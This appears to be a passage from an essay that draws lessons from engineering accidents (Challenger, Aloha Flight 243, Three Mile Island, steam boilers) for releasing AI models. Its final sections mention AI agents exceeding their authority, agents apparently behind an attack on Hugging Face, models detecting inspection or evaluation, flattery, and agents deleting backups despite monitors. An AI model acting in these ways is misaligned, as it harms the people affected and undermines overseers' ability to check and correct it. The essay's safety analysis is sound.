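NASA had a stopping rule, but it failed. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint, could waive it, and was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. More senior managers apparently did not know the constraint existed. A stopping rule is more likely to work if the person who can waive it is not responsible for the schedule, and if every waiver is reported in writing to someone outside the project. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar separation for AI companies. They also want each new stage of a release to require positive evidence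 of safety, so that nobody has to prove that a stage is dangerous to stop it.

A developer that has promised customers a model on a certain date will find it hard to obey its own rule about when to stop. Leaving a few spare weeks before the date makes stopping easier. A clause that relaxes the rule when a competitor moves ahead will apply just when the pressure to continue is greatest.

The developer should also decide in advance what would allow it to continue after an anomaly. Its explanation of the anomaly should lead to a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong, because an explanation can be plausible, as Mulloy's was, and still not be enough. The developer should test that prediction at the last safe step before going further. If an agent has exceeded its authority, for example, the developer might repeat the same tasks with the supposed cause removed and check that the rate of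 such actions falls as far as the explanation implies. The tester also has to check that the rate did not fall because of evaluation awareness.

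## Relying on experience where prediction runs out

Sometimes engineers get no anomaly to investigate before a machine fails, because everything they have measured agrees with a belief that is false. John Downer, who studied the judgement behind bird tests, argues that some of these failures are unavoidable. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls them *epistemic accidents*, meaning failures caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. His argument is roughly this:

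1. Engineers have to decide that a machine is safe before they have much experience of it, so they rely on tests, calculations and models.
2. All of these leave things out, and engineers use their theories of how the machine works to choose what to include.
3. The same theory often guides both the design and the test. If it is false, the design may have a flaw that the test will miss.
4. Before the failure, the false belief may have as much evidence behind it as the true ones, so engineers cannot pick it out.
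5. Some of these false beliefs will concern safety, so some machines will fail even though everyone involved reasoned well.

The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan shows how a design and its test can share an error. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, explains that the plant's designers built flood defences for the largest tsunami they thought possible. Regulators checked the defences with models that assumed the same maximum earthquake as the designers had, so their approval added little evidence that the plant was safe. In 2011 a larger tsunami overwhelmed it. Downer says the designers relied on the best seismology of their day, but concedes that the case is weaker if the operators should have kept up with later research. The assumed maximum may have been reasonable when engineers designed the plant but no longer reasonable by 2011.

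The argument shows that epistemic accidents must exist, but not how common they are. Downer thinks most accidents are avoidable, and another of his examples suggests that outsiders can catch some of the errors he describes. In the 1990s a German company altered a soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Downer, the standard American safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil instead, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. People still dispute how close the bacterium came to release, but the researchers found the flaw because they had different assumptions and ran a different test.

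### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main case is a Boeing 737 that was flying between two Hawaiian islands on 28 April 1988. At 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away, and the wind swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft. The pilots landed on Maui with the other 94 people alive. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-297 N73711, Thursday 28 April 1988*, the aircraft was built in 1969 and had made 89,680 flights, averaging 24 minutes each.

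Boeing had planned for cracks in the skin. Strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out while the rest of the fuselage held. The designers allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long, because they thought a broken engine blade would cause the worst damage. They drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as predicted.

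They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they had planned for each aircraft, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made about 20% more flights than planned, but still far fewer than the 150,000 simulated in the test.

The test section was new and dry, and its sheets of metal were properly bonded. On early 737s, Boeing joined overlapping sheets with rivets and a glue that came on refrigerated tape. If workers applied the tape too cold, moisture condensed on it. If the tape warmed too soon, the glue began to set before workers had applied it. On the Aloha aircraft the bond was poor, and salt water crept between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart. This put more stress on the rivets, and fatigue cracks grew from the rivet holes.

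Boeing and the airlines believed that no crack could grow from an invisible size to 40 inches between two inspections. They were thinking of a single crack, but small cracks were growing at many neighbouring holes. Suppose the holes in a row are an inch apart, and each hole with its cracks measures 0.4 inches from end to end. Only 0.6 inches of sound metal then remain between neighbouring holes. When one of these strips of metal breaks, its load passes to the next, which may break at once. The longest crack can then grow from 0.4 inches to more than 40 in a moment, leaving inspectors no chance to find it at an intermediate length. The cracks on Flight 243 joined in this way and ran past the tear straps.

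### The warnings before the accident

The obvious objection to Downer is that people had plenty of warning. Boeing had issued a bulletin on inspecting and repairing these joints in 1972, revised it in 1974 and upgraded it to an alert in 1987. The FAA ordered inspections that year, but only of a different row of joints. Aloha had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. Flight Safety Australia's *Aloha 243* reports that Boeing had also recommended detailed inspections of critical joints on aircraft with more than 40,000 flights, and the accident aircraft had made more than twice that many. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* reports that a passenger saw a crack in the skin as she boarded but did not mention it to the crew.

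The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage (NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*). Board member Joseph Nall dissented because he thought the whole airline system had been slow to deal with ageing aircraft. Another member, Jim Burnett, said the FAA had not followed through on Boeing's alerts (Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*).

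Downer replies that the warnings look clear only to people who know what happened. Airlines always have bulletins to work through and small cracks to repair, and almost none of these lead to harm. Engineers who believed that cracks grew slowly and that the skin would tear safely had little reason to single out these warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Aloha Maintenance Checks Inadequate, FAA Found* reported Aloha's claim that FAA inspectors had called its faults typical of airlines across the country. If true, this would support Downer, but the airline was defending itself.

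Downer's reply explains how the roof failed better than it excuses the neglect. Hardly anyone expected small cracks to join up and defeat the tear straps, but mechanics did not need to foresee this, because the roof would probably have held if they had found the corroded joint and repaired it as Boeing advised. Downer says his argument stands with or without this case, which is logically true. But judging how often reasonable beliefs cause disasters requires clear examples, and Flight 243 is a mixed one because neglected maintenance also contributed.

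After the accident, engineers knew what to look for. The FAA ordered airlines to replace 7,200 rivets in each of the 291 oldest 737s, about 2.1 million in all. Airlines could fly these aircraft no higher than 26,000 feet until they had inspected the rivet holes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FAA Orders New Rivets in Boeing 737s*. The Flight Safety Foundation counts about 100 FAA directives on widespread fatigue damage.

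### Normal accidents

Epistemic accidents are easy to confuse with the *normal accidents* that Charles Perrow described in 1984, because both can happen to careful people. In a normal accident, small faults that engineers understand combine in a way that nobody foresaw. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. The backup valves were shut, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, and its light gave a false reading.

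Perrow expected such accidents in systems whose parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot easily follow (complexity) and in which the effects spread too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Even very unlikely combinations of faults matter if there are enough of them. If a plant has a billion possible fatal combinations, each with an independent one in a billion chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs that year is about 63%.

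An epistemic accident is likely to recur, because every machine that relies on the same false belief has the same flaw. If Flight 243 had disappeared into the sea, other old 737s would probably have failed in the same way, just as a second Comet broke up three months after the first. Investigating an epistemic accident can therefore prevent the next one. The next normal accident will almost certainly involve a different combination of failures, and Downer thinks engineers learn little from normal accidents except that complex, tightly coupled systems are dangerous.

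Three Mile Island suggests that he goes too far. In a 1992 paper (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), software safety researcher Nancy Leveson describes how the plant's computer fell hours behind in printing alarms while the operators had minutes to decide. She adds that nuclear engineers had taken little interest in the design of operators' displays before the accident. A bad display can make many different combinations of faults harder to handle, so improving it may prevent accidents that have little else in common.

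### Why airliners are so reliable

Downer argues that no test could establish the level of reliability airliners seem to have. He puts the average time between failures of their critical systems at more than a billion hours. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes this to decades of learning from aircraft in service.

Manufacturers kept to much the same basic design and delayed or gave up attractive innovations. They were slow to adopt composite materials, for example, because decades of experience with aluminium would no longer have applied. Downer calls this reluctance to change *innovative restraint*. Airlines flew these similar aircraft tens of millions of times. Investigators studied the failures and near misses, companies accepted findings of fault, and the lessons still applied to the next aircraft because it had changed so little.

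Suppose a new airliner has three hidden flaws, which cause an accident once every 1 million, 10 million and 100 million flight hours. A fleet that flies 20 million hours a year will reveal the most common flaw after about 18 days on average, the next after six months and the rarest after five years. Engineers who correct each flaw without disturbing the rest of the design will end up with a very safe aircraft. If they instead replace the design with a completely new one every three years, the rarest flaw has a 55% chance of still being hidden at the first replacement, and the new design may have rare flaws of its own.

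This is a plausible explanation of aviation's record, but it is hard to separate from other explanations. Navigation equipment and pilot training improved over the same decades, and Perrow thought exotic new materials had made aircraft safer. The jet engine was a radical design, but it became more reliable than the piston engines it replaced. Downer could answer that this took a long time and many accidents. The head of the FAA told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was a process of fifty to seventy years.

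People also have to keep applying what they have learned. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, apparently because workers had left out some bolts. Preventing this required no new knowledge. Downer takes the accident as a sign that Boeing's culture had declined, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

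### Steam boilers and software

Leveson's paper describes what happens when people use a technology widely before they understand it. James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because they made explosions more likely. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were cheaper to run and more powerful. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people.

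Engineers learned much more about the engine than about the boiler, which was the part that exploded. They fitted valves to release excess pressure and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Nobody properly understood how steam formed inside a boiler until after the middle of the century. The designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but many had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

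Thirty years of heavy use had not made boilers safe. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years investigating boiler explosions and showed that several popular theories about them were false. In 1852 Congress passed a law that finally reduced steamboat accidents, but it did not cover boilers on land. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had about half the population and enforced strict standards. Experience did little to make boilers safer until somebody investigated the failures and owners had to act on the findings.

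Leveson saw a similar pattern in the software of her own time. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software to prevent overdoses. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer then added hardware protection. Leveson wanted engineers to start with simple systems and add complexity slowly. The shutdown software at one Canadian nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check closely, while the system proposed for Sizewell B in England had 100,000.

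### Service experience with AI models

AI models change quickly. OpenAI released at least seven models between August 2025 and September 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, whereas the aircraft on Flight 243 had been in service for 19 years.

Replacing models rapidly does little harm when a fault depends only on the number of conversations, because a popular model has enough of them to reveal even a rare fault quickly. But some faults take time to develop, however heavily a technology is used. Boeing's fatigue test compressed a lifetime of flights into one experiment, but it could not reproduce 19 years of salt air. Similarly, a company might gradually stop checking the code that a model writes, and discover two years later that nobody on its staff understands its systems. By the time such a fault causes harm, the company may be using a model several versions later, and investigators will struggle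 to work out which version was responsible.

Repairs can also make earlier experience less useful. A developer who trains a model further to remove one fault may change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, as the experiments with insecure code showed. The developer then needs to check again that the model still does well on tasks it handled well before. Changing a filter or removing a tool leaves the model's weights alone, much as replacing the rivets on old 737s left the engines and rudders unchanged.

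Many companies build products on the same AI model, so a false belief about it can affect hospitals, banks and software firms on the same day. Airlines share designs too, but they buy aircraft over many years, so cracks found in the oldest ones can alert the owners of the rest. A company that reports a problem with a shared model can help all the others, though the lesson may not apply to different uses. A year of good service in a tutoring app is weak evidence of how the same model will handle a pharmacy's orders, just as flights in a dry climate were weak evidence about a 737 in Hawaii.

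In other ways AI developers are better placed than Boeing was. Where privacy rules allow, they can keep a complete record of a model's inputs and outputs, then run the same conversation a thousand times on an identical copy. The Comet investigators had to put a whole airliner in a water tank, and it was a different aircraft from the one that had crashed. Developers can also replay conversations with one model to forecast the behaviour of the next, so some of their experience with the old model still applies. They can turn each serious incident into a test for later models, although a later model may pass because it was trained on similar cases.

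These records leave out much of what goes wrong around a model. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examined real failures and found that official investigators often put less blame on the software than on how people used and supervised it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and the car's operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators' behaviour but rarely did, and the NTSB blamed the company's inadequate safety culture, which even a complete log of the software's decisions would not have shown.

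Raji and Dobbe also object to the way companies gather this kind of experience. Uber was collecting data on public roads, so pedestrians shared the risk without agreeing to take part.

### What slower change would mean

Slower change helps only if people gain experience by using a model during the extra time. A developer could release a new model first for low-risk work, while hospitals and power companies keep the older one for another year or two. It could keep the tools and permissions fixed when it changes the weights, so that investigators have fewer possible causes to consider when something fails. It could also keep retired models available for comparison, and let an independent body investigate serious failures and publish the results for other developers to use.

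Delay can also cause harm, because the new model may be safer. Suppose the old model gives dangerous advice 10 times in a million conversations and the new one 5 times. At 100 million conversations a day, keeping the old model for another 180 days leads to 90,000 extra cases of dangerous advice. Suppose also that the new model might have a hidden fault that would cause a million cases after a full release, and that 180 days of limited use would reveal it. The delay prevents more harm than it causes if the chance of such a fault is above 9%. Nobody knows that chance for a new model or can calculate it from Downer's argument.

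The developer would also lose sales and pay to run old models that customers might otherwise have given up. A country can fall behind if its rules are too strict. Leveson recounts that critics blamed regulation for the slow spread of electricity in Britain, where the rules on insulation were stricter than necessary and made installation expensive. British engineers answered that the rules prevented fires and injuries, and that accidents were common in the United States.

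Long experience with a poor design can also make it hard to replace. Downer points out that a replacement brings new uncertainties, even if it is better in principle. If today's AI models have a basic weakness that a different kind of model would avoid, a developer who insists on a long service record may stay with the current kind for years.

### Where engineering may be a poor guide

AI developers don't always need to be as cautious as aircraft makers, who had to move slowly because metal takes years to fatigue and the failures they learned from could kill people. Most of a chatbot's mistakes hurt nobody, and its developer can restore the previous version within a day. It is therefore reasonable to release and correct a program that suggests better wording for an email as quickly as other software. This approach is much less reasonable for agents that can operate other computers, since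 OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

The opposite objection is that the comparison with aviation makes people too confident. Users and attackers search for a model's weaknesses and share what they find. A model, unlike an aircraft part, may also detect that it is being inspected. A more capable model may fail in ways that were impossible for every earlier one, so a long record would not cover those failures. Finally, people can rely on learning from accidents only if the accidents are tolerable. One person died on Flight 243, but a technology whose first serious failure could kill thousands cannot become safe in the way airliners did.

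Downer largely shares this second concern. He argues that the safety of airliners does not show that engineers can make reactors equally safe, because the nuclear industry lacks aviation's long history of failures to learn from. He draws the same conclusion about new hazardous technologies in general.

These objections apply to some AI risks more than others. A developer can reasonably rely on experience for failures that appear early, do limited harm and leave a record, as long as the lessons still apply to the next model. Flattery in a chatbot meets most of these conditions, but helping someone build a biological weapon does not, because one success could be disastrous and the person responsible would hide it.

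For risks of the second sort, Leveson advises removing the hazard where possible before relying on devices that respond to it. A builder worried about fire can use materials that do not burn, or install sprinklers and depend on them to work. Similarly, a company can deny an agent access to its backups instead of relying on a monitor to detect when the agent tries to delete them. The agent will be less useful when something needs restoring, but the company no longer has to predict whether it would delete the backups. The company only has to predict whether the access controls will work, which it can test more directly.
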